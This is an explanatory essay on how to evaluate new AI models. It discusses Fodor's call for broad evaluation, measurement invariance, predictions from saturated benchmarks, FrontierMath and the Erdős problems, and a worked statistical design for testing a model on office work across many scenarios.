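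| Cause | What the firm would find | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Given every document for a real shop, the model alone gets 60% of entries right | A better model, and a benchmark with more realistic items |
| People and the model work badly together | The model alone gets 90% of the shop's entries right, but owners using it get 60% | Training for owners, or a program that asks them for missing details |
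| The outcome needs other abilities | Owners using the model get 90% right, but nobody asks a supplier for a missing invoice, so the accounts are unusable | Someone to do the remaining work |

*ChatBench* comes closest to isolating the second cause, because it tested GPT-4o alone and people using GPT-4o on the same questions. When GPT-4o alone gets a mathematics question right and people using it get the question wrong, the model is able to answer that question.

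No user was involved when the maintainers reviewed the models' patches, so poor cooperation can't explain those results. The models may have been unable to write code to the projects' standards, or nobody may have told them what the standards were. METR could test which is true by giving the models each project's style rules and a chance to revise. If the maintainers then accepted the models' patches about as often as the human ones, the models would already have had the ability to meet the standards.

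The biology trial probably involved all three causes. The models often gave wrong technical answers on one of the tasks. The novices may not have known what to ask or how to recognise a mistake. The work also required manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues can't say how much each cause contributed. To find out, a researcher could add a group advised by a human expert. If that group also did badly, even perfect answers from a model probably wouldn't have been enough.

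### Keeping the results current

Trials take months to run and publish, so all the models in these studies are now out of date. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The gaps that METR and *ChatBench* measured may be smaller for current models, or larger if developers have improved test scores faster than performance outside the tests.

The bookkeeping firm can reduce this delay by keeping the 30 shops' records private and running each new model on them. Accountants would still have to check the accounts, and they should re-mark some old ones each time to make sure their standards haven't changed. But the firm would need a new trial to see how owners work with a new model, since a model that asks better questions might get better answers from them.

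## Whether each new model needs its own broad evaluation

Few firms can repeat such a study for every new model, so they need to know when older results are good enough. In February 2025 Fodor, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, argued that benchmark scores alone can't show that a model reasons well in general. He called for "careful systematic evaluation" of new models "across a range of scenarios". A scenario is a type of task in a setting, with its own users, materials and standard of success, such as sorting out a shop's month-end accounts.

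### Fodor's argument

Fodor's first premise is that developers fit their models to benchmarks. He includes leaked test items and practice, but also the way developers choose a model's design, settings and training data partly by what raises its scores, since high scores bring publications, customers and press coverage. He cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. A model can become better at the benchmark than at similar tasks, even if it never saw a test item.

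His second premise is that many items have little relevance to real work. He cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, academics and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to make decisions. Most doubted that they could learn much about real tasks from the scores. He makes a similar complaint about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning assignments meant to show whether models can do the work of AI researchers. The assignments are fairly small, clearly defined and unconnected. Models could also submit many slightly different solutions and see how each scored, which people had little time to do in the eight hours allowed.

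The third premise is that nobody has shown that scores predict performance in general. A task that requires intelligence from a person may not require it from a machine, though people tend to assume it does. Chess is the usual example, because a chess program can beat any grandmaster and be useless at everything else.

These are good reasons not to rely on scores alone, but they don't quite support Fodor's conclusion. If the trouble is that nobody has checked the benchmarks, researchers could check them thoroughly once and then use them for every later model. The argument also needs the premise that evidence about how well a benchmark works for today's models may not hold for next year's. Fodor doesn't spell this out, though it is the best reason for testing each new model.

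### The stronger claim about heuristics

Fodor also claims, more ambitiously, that language models fail to learn the underlying structure of tasks and rely on superficial rules of thumb based on statistical patterns. Part of his evidence comes from altered test items, and later work has weakened that part of his case. He also cites a study of false-belief tasks in which GPT-4 scored zero on two of five versions and nearly 100% on slightly different ones. In another study, language models beat neuroscientists at predicting the results of experiments from abstracts. A follow-up found the same effect in models trained on text with the letters in reverse order, so these models can't have been reading the abstracts as a person would.

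Someone can accept the call for more testing and still reject the claim that language models rely on superficial heuristics. A model's score can be accurate or inflated whether the model reasons soundly or uses heuristics. If we already knew that every language model relied on superficial heuristics, there would be less reason to evaluate the next one. Most of Fodor's evidence concerns GPT-4, BERT and other models of their time. He extended his conclusion to OpenAI's o1 and o3 mainly on theoretical grounds, while acknowledging that they were too new for any significant evaluation to have been published.

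In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) distinguish formal competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to do things such as reason or understand other people. They judged that the models of the time were close to human level in formal competence in English but "patchy" in functional competence, where results depended on the domain and on the task within it.

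"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" warns that fluent writing makes people overestimate a model's thinking. Even in humans, the ability to think doesn't always depend on language. People with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can sometimes still play chess and do arithmetic. If a model's abilities are uneven, an evaluator needs several tasks in each domain, with differently worded prompts. Any single version of a false-belief question would have given a very misleading idea of GPT-4.

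Saxon and colleagues share many of Fodor's complaints but doubt that anyone should try to measure general capabilities. Their example is the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. It is faster than chimpanzees at solving a puzzle about the order in which to eat its food, because its living depends on similar choices. Someone building a robot wrasse would test it on those choices and would have no reason to test it on school mathematics.

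They apply the same reasoning to HELM, a large collection of existing benchmarks sorted into scenarios. Many of the tests may be valid for their own tasks, but together they cover only a tiny part of what people might ask a model to do.

Testing a model only on the job in question, as Saxon and colleagues recommend, doesn't help a developer whose customers will use the model for almost anything. The researchers acknowledge that wanting to describe such a model's general abilities is legitimate, but they think current tests don't make that possible.

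### Measurement invariance

The missing premise in Fodor's argument is about what psychologists call measurement invariance, the condition that a score means the same thing for different groups of test takers. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a paper on bias tests in different languages, applies the same idea to two versions of a test, whose scores are comparable only if both versions measure the same thing. For models, the condition is that

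P(correct | ability, model) = P(correct | ability)

for every item. Once we know a model's ability, knowing which model it is should tell us nothing more about its chance of getting the item right.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm has studied 40 models and found that a model's benchmark score roughly equals the percentage of entries it gets right in a real shop's books. Half the benchmark's 100 questions are in plain language and half are in the style of a professional exam. Then a developer releases a model trained on thousands of past exam papers.

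| | Plain questions | Exam-style questions | Benchmark score | Entries right in a real shop's books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| New model | 70% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The two models keep the shop's books equally well, but the new one scores 10 points higher on the benchmark. Although the firm's earlier study was sound, its prediction for the new model is wrong.

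Here the firm could notice the problem by comparing scores on the two kinds of question. If the training had raised both scores by 10 points, the results would look exactly like those of a better bookkeeper. Only evidence from outside the test, such as the shop's books, would show that the model had not improved at bookkeeping.

New tools can also change what a test measures. A test of long multiplication measures arithmetic if the model works out the answers itself, but if the model has a calculator, the test mostly measures whether the model uses it.

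*Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI models, concludes that we can't assume invariance for MMLU (that it measures the same ability in every model), because developers have fine-tuned their models to different degrees and on different data. An MMLU leaderboard still shows which model does best on MMLU's questions, but using the scores to compare the models' underlying ability requires more evidence.

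Models with nearly the same score can be good at different things. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives the example of OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models of the same size whose totals on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761. One is better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at logical deduction, but a single "reasoning" score would make them look interchangeable. This difference doesn't prove that any item is unfair to either model, since they may just have different strengths.

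Invariance can also fail between people and models. According to Fodor, human experts did four times as well as non-experts on the hardest questions in the science benchmark GPQA, but only twice as well on easier ones. Language models scored about the same on both. He takes this as a possible sign that the models rely on superficial heuristics. Another explanation is that obscure facts are no harder than familiar ones for a model that has read about both. Either way, questions that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for models.

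### Predicting a new model from older ones

Evaluators could skip much of the testing if they could predict a new model's abilities. The general factor helps with such predictions, but they can still be far off for any one model. Researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions tried a more ambitious kind of prediction in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They wanted to know whether a benchmark is still useful once it is saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

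They grouped models by the half-year of their release. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest models from one half-year all solved it. The researchers then tested models from the next half-year using only saturated items that these models had solved. The scores were therefore all perfect and couldn't separate the models, but the transcripts still showed how each model had reached its answers. The researchers tried to predict from these transcripts how well the models would do on the harder items.

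In the most successful method, a language model compared pairs of transcripts and judged which showed more ability. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. This is a 5.3-fold improvement, but the baseline was weak. Lacking useful information, it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, although newer models are usually better. A baseline that allowed for normal progress might have done much better. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

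The method failed badly in mathematics for early 2025, when the study first included reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. All five reasoning models were much better than predicted, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three ordinary models from that period. A squared error of 6.20 corresponds to about 2.5 units on the study's ability scale. In the simplest version of the statistical model behind such scales, that is the difference between a 50% and a 92% chance of solving the same item. Hiding the reasoning from the judge roughly halved the error, so the extra text explains only part of the failure.

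A new training method changed the relation between how a model's work looks and what the model can do. Predictions from older models are useful when the new model resembles them, but an evaluator has to test the new model to find out whether it does. The study also predicted results only on harder benchmark items, not performance at work.

### Objections to the demand

A broad evaluation is a set of benchmarks, so Fodor's premises apply to it too. If he is right that developers fit models to tests and that nobody knows what the tests predict, adding 50 more tests of the same kind won't help. This is a good objection to collections like HELM, but it is weaker against an evaluation made of new items that developers couldn't have fitted their models to, drawn from scenarios that matter to the people who will use the model. Evaluators would still need to check its results against outcomes, and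 once the items are public, developers can start fitting models to them too.

Whenever a model passes in one scenario, critics can also demand a test in another. Saxon and colleagues wonder whether any collection of narrow tests would be large enough to satisfy critics, and Mahowald and colleagues warn that the temptation to change the standard once a model meets it leads people to overlook real advances. Evaluators can guard against this by stating the claim, the scenarios and the pass mark before testing. If the model passes, the claim stands unless someone finds a fault in the test. A critic who then proposes a new scenario is asking about a broader claim.

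An accountant who passes her exams can start work without being tested in dozens of scenarios, because the exam board has seen many earlier candidates go on to jobs and she resembles them in most of the ways that matter. If she can explain how to reconcile two accounts, she will probably also notice that a receipt is missing. Mahowald and colleagues point out that we learned to judge minds by what people say, and that those habits mislead us about language models. Employers also check references, set probation periods and supervise beginners, which amounts to an evaluation in real conditions.

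### FrontierMath and the open problems

Events since February 2025 partly test Fodor's doubts about FrontierMath. He welcomed its unpublished problems but objected that its creators had assumed, without evidence, that models need deep understanding to solve them, as people do. Because the answers were all numerical, he thought a model might do well by guessing them with "complex but superficial heuristics".

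Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The first score is for the original 50 problems and the second for a corrected set of 43, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a model scoring 5% would have solved only about 9% of the others.

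Unsolved problems are a better test of whether a model is just guessing. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a set of 68 such problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open on his site in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

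GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

This supports Fodor's view that a high score leaves a lot unknown. Nobody could have inferred from Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 how it would do on open problems. But its 3% on those problems doesn't discredit the Tier 4 score, because no human had solved them either. Writing a proof in Lean is also a large task. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Astra may have found arguments that it couldn't formalise within the budget.

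The successes are hard to reconcile with the claim about superficial heuristics. Astra couldn't have memorised solutions that didn't exist, and guessing the right answer isn't enough when a computer checks the whole proof. It may well have used heuristics to decide what to try, but mathematicians do the same, and using heuristics in this way isn't superficial.

Earlier claims about Erdős problems show why each new claim needs checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found the solutions in existing papers that Bloom didn't know about. But anyone who concluded from this that language models could only look up proofs would have been wrong about Astra within a year.

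### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results in fields from number theory to theoretical computer science. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had expanded such evaluations because its existing mathematics benchmarks were saturated.

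OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%) doesn't give the model's success rate, because OpenAI chose what to publish and some of the proofs may be wrong. OpenAI also hasn't published the problems the model failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can tell what kinds of problem the model is bad at, which is one of the main things a broad evaluation should show.

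The manuscripts have not been fully verified. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error in one proof that the other two papers depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

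A person still has to confirm that a Lean proof proves what the accompanying paper claims. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the Lean version is probably a real solution.

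Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. Those solutions came from a different model under different conditions, so the 17 aren't comparable with Astra's two. But Astra's 3% in September was badly out of date within weeks as an estimate of what AI could do with these problems.

### Which premises survive

There is still a risk to check for that developers have fitted a model to benchmarks, but the extent varies between models. The leading models did about as well on GSM1k's new problems as on GSM8K's older ones. Astra's proofs also suggest that much of the rise in FrontierMath scores reflects real progress in mathematics.

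Fodor's complaint about relevance was a fair criticism of most benchmarks in early 2025. It applies less to newer tests such as the Remote Labor Index and AA-Briefcase, though these have their own gaps. His premise about prediction is the strongest, because few studies compare benchmark scores with outcomes outside the test.

The claim that language models in general rely on superficial heuristics is unjustified. Some models probably do on some tasks, and we can find out which by following Fodor's own recommendation to test the model in question. Evidence about GPT-4's weaknesses, like evidence about its strengths, may not apply to a new model.

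His recommendation is still too broad if it means that every release needs a full evaluation. How much testing a model needs depends on what is claimed about it and what has changed since the last evaluation. If the bookkeeping firm moves to a slightly updated version of the model it already uses, repeating the test on its 30 shops' records may be enough. If the new version was trained differently or has new tools, the firm should also check whether its benchmark still predicts the quality of the accounts. A developer who claims that the same model can reason in general needs evidence from many scenarios beyond bookkeeping.

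## Running a broad evaluation of a new model

If a developer says its new model can do the routine office work of small businesses, an evaluator needs tasks from many scenarios to check the claim. The evaluator should settle most of the evaluation's design before getting access to the model.

### Before the model arrives

The evaluator starts by writing down the claim and the pass rule. Here the claim is that the model completes at least 75% of such tasks to a standard an office manager would accept, and at least 50% in every scenario. The model passes the first part if the whole 95% interval for its average lies above 75%, and fails the second part if the interval for any scenario lies below 50%.

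NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance from a network that includes nine countries and the European Union. It recommends preregistration, which means evaluators document and approve their experiments, and even a draft results report, before they start work on the model. Evaluators can't easily leave out a bad result later if the draft has an empty row for each scenario.

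Next, the evaluator lists scenarios and samples from them. The evaluator could ask the owners of 60 small businesses what their staff did last month and group the answers into 200 scenarios, such as closing a café's accounts, answering a letter from the tax office, or rearranging a staff rota when two people are ill. The evaluator then draws 40 scenarios at random, rather than picking 40 that a computer can mark. Automated grading would be cheaper, but NAAIMES warns that it tempts evaluators to measure whatever is easy to score.

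Writers then produce 25 new items for each scenario, 1,000 in all, from real paperwork with the names changed. They also make altered versions of some items, for example by adding an irrelevant invoice, to check whether the model relies on shortcuts. The altered versions shouldn't count towards the 1,000, because a model that solves an item will usually solve its altered version too.

The evaluator needs separate items for trying out prompts and settings. According to NAAIMES, choosing settings on the same items that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. Using 700 of 1,000 expert-written items for tuning would be a waste. A few dozen might be enough, preferably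 from scenarios outside the 40, because a prompt tuned on café accounts may work unusually well even on café accounts the evaluator has never tried.

### Why breadth matters more than the number of items

Models can be much better at some kinds of work than others. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in long tasks. An average over scenarios is therefore uncertain for two reasons, because other scenarios might have given a different result and so might other items. The variance of the average is

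variance = *s*²/*S* + *i*²/*N*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the model's true performance between scenarios, *S* is the number of scenarios in the test, *i* is the standard deviation of results between items in the same scenario, and *N* is the total number of items. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

Let *s* be 15 percentage points and *i* be 40, the value for right-or-wrong items that a model solves 80% of the time.

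| Scenarios | Items in total | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 4.5 |

A hundred items from 50 scenarios give a slightly more precise average than 1,000 items from ten scenarios. With 40 scenarios, the 95% margin is about 5 points, so the office model would need to score a little over 80% to pass.

The evaluator can't detect the problem from a single scenario, since estimating *s* takes at least two. The usual formula for 1,000 items would give a margin of error of about 2.5 points, but the true margin would be about 30 points if the score were used to estimate performance on office work in general.

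The formula assumes that the evaluator sampled the scenarios at random from a much larger number and that each has the same number of items. If the evaluator chose scenarios that seemed likely to suit the model, the average will be too high, and the formula won't show it. But if the test includes every scenario in the claim, as when a firm uses a model for six jobs and tests all six, the first term disappears.

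The same figures would give a standard error of 2.5 points for GDPval's 44 occupations, 5.3 for GDPx's 11 domains and 8.6 for AA-Briefcase's four projects. These numbers are useful for comparing the benchmarks' designs, but they aren't real error bars, because none of the three sampled its fields at random and nobody has shown that *s* is 15 for any of them.

New scenarios also cost more than new items, because each needs its own experts and materials. For a fixed budget, the most precise average comes from using about

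(*i*/*s*) × √(cost of a scenario/cost of an item)

items per scenario. If setting up a scenario costs $2,500 and each item costs $100, this is 2.67 × 5, or about 13. A budget of $100,000 then pays for 26 scenarios with 13 items each, and the standard error is 3.7 points. Spending the same money on ten scenarios with 75 items each would give 5.0.

### Running the model

Before the main run, the evaluator sets the harness, the tools and the effort allowed, since a different harness can change a score by more than ten points. NAAIMES distinguishes scoring outputs from obtaining them. The scoring should be the same for every model, but the prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

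For the office claim, the evaluator would test the product a small business can buy, with its safety filters on. Someone investigating whether a model could help make a weapon might need the filters off. The evaluator should report which version they tested and how much reasoning effort they allowed the model.

A small trial run comes first and can expose faults in the software and in the service that supplies the model. NAAIMES advises comparing early results with published scores, because a provider may run a degraded version of a model without anyone noticing.

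Repeat runs show how consistent the model is, but extra questions are sometimes a better use of money. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes how to separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one involving word problems about small tables and the other judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models' results varied less between attempts but more between questions. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding questions to the table task and from repeating runs of the argument task.

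Two extreme cases show how much the effect of repeat runs on *i* can vary. If the office model has an 80% chance of solving every item, four runs per item reduce *i* from 40 to 20. If it always solves 80% of the items and never solves the others, *i* stays at 40 no matter how many times the evaluator repeats them. Repeat runs do not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios in either case.

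### The human baseline

A score of 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks. For the office claim, the model should be compared with people who do such work for a living. They should have the same files, instructions and tools as the model, and the same chance to ask questions. The graders shouldn't know whether a person or the model did the work.

Time is harder to match between people and models. A person may need three hours for a task that a model finishes in ten minutes, and a model can try many solutions while a person tries one, as models could in RE-Bench. People couldn't finish such a task in ten minutes, so the evaluator should give them a normal amount of time and publish the time and cost for both.

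Few people will score 100%. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches, so a 60% acceptance rate for a model would have been close to the human level, even though it looks like a clear failure.

The number of people matters for the same reason as the number of scenarios. If people's true averages have a standard deviation of 12 points and ten people take part, the standard error of the human average can't fall below 3.8 points, however many items each person does. If the budget covers 200 human attempts, having 20 people do ten items each is better than having five people do 40 each.

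NAAIMES also allows for AI baselines. An older model costs far less to test than a group of office managers, and comparing the two models' scores on the same items shows whether the new one has improved, but not whether either is good enough.

### Finding out what went wrong

NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep complete records of what the model and any model grader did, and to sort the failures into categories. For the office tasks, the categories might be overlooking a relevant file, getting the arithmetic wrong, misreading the request, refusing it, and running out of time. A language model can do the first sorting if people check a sample of its decisions.

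Evaluators should check successes as well as failures, because correcting only the failures can inflate the score. In the example, the model passes 800 of the 1,000 items. The evaluator reads 60 of the 200 failures, chosen at random, and finds that the grader was wrong about 12 of them. That suggests about 40 of the failures should have been passes, which would raise the score from 80% to 84%. But if the grader was also wrong about three of 60 randomly chosen successes, about 40 of the 800 passes are probably wrong, and the score goes back to 80%.

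Someone reading thousands of long transcripts may not need all of each one. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, removing any one third of every transcript did not make a model judge's predictions significantly worse in mathematics and coding. In cybersecurity, removing the last third made them clearly worse. The judge was comparing models' general ability, though, so someone looking for a particular mistake may still have to read the whole transcript.

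### Reporting each scenario

The report should give the result for each scenario as well as the average, because a business that mainly needs staff rotas has little use for an average over 40 kinds of work. But with 25 items per scenario, each result has a standard error of about 8 points. Even if the model were equally good at everything, its worst result out of 40 would typically be about 17 points below its average just by chance.

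A scenario with a low score therefore needs a second test on new items before anyone calls it a weakness. If the model scores 40% on rotas and then 35% on 100 new rota tasks, the new interval runs from about 26% to 44%. The model has failed the second part of the claim. The developer can still make a narrower claim that excludes rotas, provided the report also includes the original claim and the failure.

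### HELM's grid

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), usually called HELM, introduced a grid of scenarios against performance measures. It defines a scenario as a combination of task, domain and language, such as answering questions about news in English. The original evaluation covered 30 models from 12 organisations and 42 scenarios, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*. For 16 core scenarios, it used seven kinds of measure, including accuracy, efficiency, toxicity and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right).

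These 16 scenarios and seven measures make 112 combinations, and HELM had results for 98 of them. A grid of the combinations makes the 14 missing results easy to see, whereas a list of benchmark scores doesn't. The grid also shows whether a model is accurate but slow, or accurate in one scenario and toxic in another.

HELM's researchers selected scenarios for coverage rather than at random, so the variance formula doesn't strictly apply to its averages. They meant it to be a "living benchmark" that would change with the technology. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) later added an Arabic leaderboard built from seven existing benchmarks. But the project stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on 1 June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, so they don't cover models released since then. Volunteers still maintain the software, so an evaluator can reuse it, but some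 scenarios may stop working when the outside services they depend on change.

### Rating what each item requires

HELM's results don't show why a model fails in a scenario or how it would do in one that HELM left out. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to answer both questions by rating how much each test item demands of a model.

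The researchers wrote 18 scales for rating what a test item demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate figure gives the chance that a guess would be wrong. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

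The researchers then ran 15 models on the items. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, using only items whose other demands are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B's ability on knowledge of natural science was 4.3, and it solved 62% of the items used to estimate it. Adding thousands of copies of the hardest items would lower its score to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Abilities should therefore be easier to compare than percentages between two editions of a test.

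They trained a small statistical program for each model to predict its success on new items, using the model's past results and the items' ratings. They then measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to an item the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing would score 50%. The scores are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the stronger ones.

| Items to predict | Correct ordering | Average error in predicted success rates |
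|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 84% | 1 point |
| Items from tasks left out of the training | 81% | 2 points |
| Items from benchmarks left out of the training | 75% | 4 points |

The researchers trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It did equally well on familiar tasks but scored only 79% on new ones. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds for the small program.

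The last row is the most relevant to a new scenario, and 75% isn't good enough to replace a test. The program also has to learn from the new model's own results, so the evaluator still has to run the model. The drop on unfamiliar benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, which is unfortunate because the leading models now work this way. The researchers think more varied and harder items would help. OpenAI's o1 already solved 84% of the set, so today's best models could probably solve most of it easily.

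The ratings may be most useful before any model runs. For instance, an evaluator can rate the 1,000 office items to see whether any require much understanding of other people. When Zhou and colleagues rated existing benchmarks, they found that a civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. They found only about 300 items for which understanding minds was the main demand.

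### Adaptive testing

Another way to save money is to choose each item based on how the model did on the previous ones. Many exams for people do this, giving a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, so that candidates spend little time on questions that are far too easy or too hard for them.

In the simplest version, the chance *p* that a model solves an item depends on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. The information that an item gives about ability is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for an item the model has a 50% chance of solving, but only 0.0475 for one with a 95% chance. A hundred items of the first kind therefore give as much information as about 526 of the second.

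Evaluators need to know the difficulty of every item in the test in advance, which usually means running older models on all of them. The item writers' opinions aren't a good substitute. NIST tested 22 leading models on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and found only a weak relation between the difficulty the writers had assigned and the difficulty for the models. Difficulties estimated from older models may also be wrong for a new model trained differently.

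Adaptive testing works best within a single ability. If the software can choose from all 40 office scenarios, it may take most of its items from the few whose difficulty suits the model, and the evaluation will lose its breadth. Running a short adaptive test in each scenario would be safer. Adaptive tests also estimate ability on a scale, so the evaluator still needs a representative sample of items to say what share of the work the model can do.

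### Who tested the models of 2026

Developers usually publish the results of their own tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. They have the best access and the most time, but they also choose which tests to run and which results to publish. For bias, they often report only accuracy on BBQ, which can't show how a model treats people in hiring, lending or medical advice.

Some government institutes get access to models before release. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The announcement doesn't name the tests or give results, so outsiders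 can't judge how broad the evaluations were.

Later in 2026 the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, and the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, and that the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. With 600 questions, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to support a claim about this kind of chemistry, but another 600 questions of the same kind wouldn't support a claim about science in general.

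NIST also started a programme in July 2026 in which outside experts contribute private datasets and developers submit models to be tested on them. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* lists quantum science, genomics and public safety as the first fields. This is closer to the design described here, because the items are private and the number of scenarios can grow. The contributors decide which fields to add, though, so the collection won't be a random sample. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes another project, in which NIST is helping US government agencies test models on their own work.

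Independent evaluators mostly test one area in depth. For example, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol supports a claim about software tasks, and Epoch AI's test on the Erdős problems supports one about mathematics. Anyone combining such results needs to check that they come from the same version of a model with similar settings.

Official guidance is still developing. NIST's draft on automated benchmarks covers choosing them, running them and reporting the results. The NAAIMES guidance builds on that draft, but leaves out the interpretation of results and gives no rule for how many scenarios to include. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, which was open for comment until October, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design an assessment around their own goals. It would suit the bookkeeping firm better than a general leaderboard.

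### Cost, access and time

Running Claude Opus 5.5 three times on 1,000 items would cost about $154,000 at its cost per task on GDPx. If a person needed 20 minutes to grade each result, grading would take 1,000 hours, or five weeks for five full-time graders. An evaluator with two weeks before a release would have to let a model do most of the grading and have people check a sample from every scenario.

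The evaluator can prepare the scenarios, items and human baseline months before getting access to the model, then spend the access period running the model and reading the results. If the developer changes the model before release, the evaluator should rerun at least some of the items on the final version.

Models that anyone can download pose a different problem, because someone has to run them on powerful computers. Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that NIST was looking for companies that could do this quickly for newly released models.

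### Choosing a smaller evaluation

Reusing public benchmarks is the cheapest option, but many are now too easy. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. NAAIMES does not settle what evaluators with little money should prioritize.

For a claim about average performance, the variance formula suggests cutting items within scenarios before cutting whole scenarios. With the same figures as before, 120 items give a standard error of 4.4 points if they come from 40 scenarios, 6.0 if they come from 10 and 8.3 if they come from 4. Demand ratings can help evaluators decide which items to drop. Zhou and colleagues mostly removed items whose ratings duplicated those of other items, and the smaller set gave nearly the same ability profiles for all 15 models.

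Three items per scenario are too few to support a conclusion about any single scenario. If the main worry is a serious failure at payroll, the evaluator should test payroll thoroughly and make no claim about the rest. A narrow claim with good evidence is more useful to the business than a broad one with a margin of error of 17 points.

The evaluator can also work in two stages. In the office example, a score of 60% on the first 120 items would be enough to reject the claim that the model can do 75% of the work, and a score of 95% would be enough to accept the first part of that claim. The evaluator would test the model on more items only if the score fell in between. The plan has to fix both stages in advance and set a stricter pass mark for the first, because a model with two chances to pass is more likely to pass by luck.

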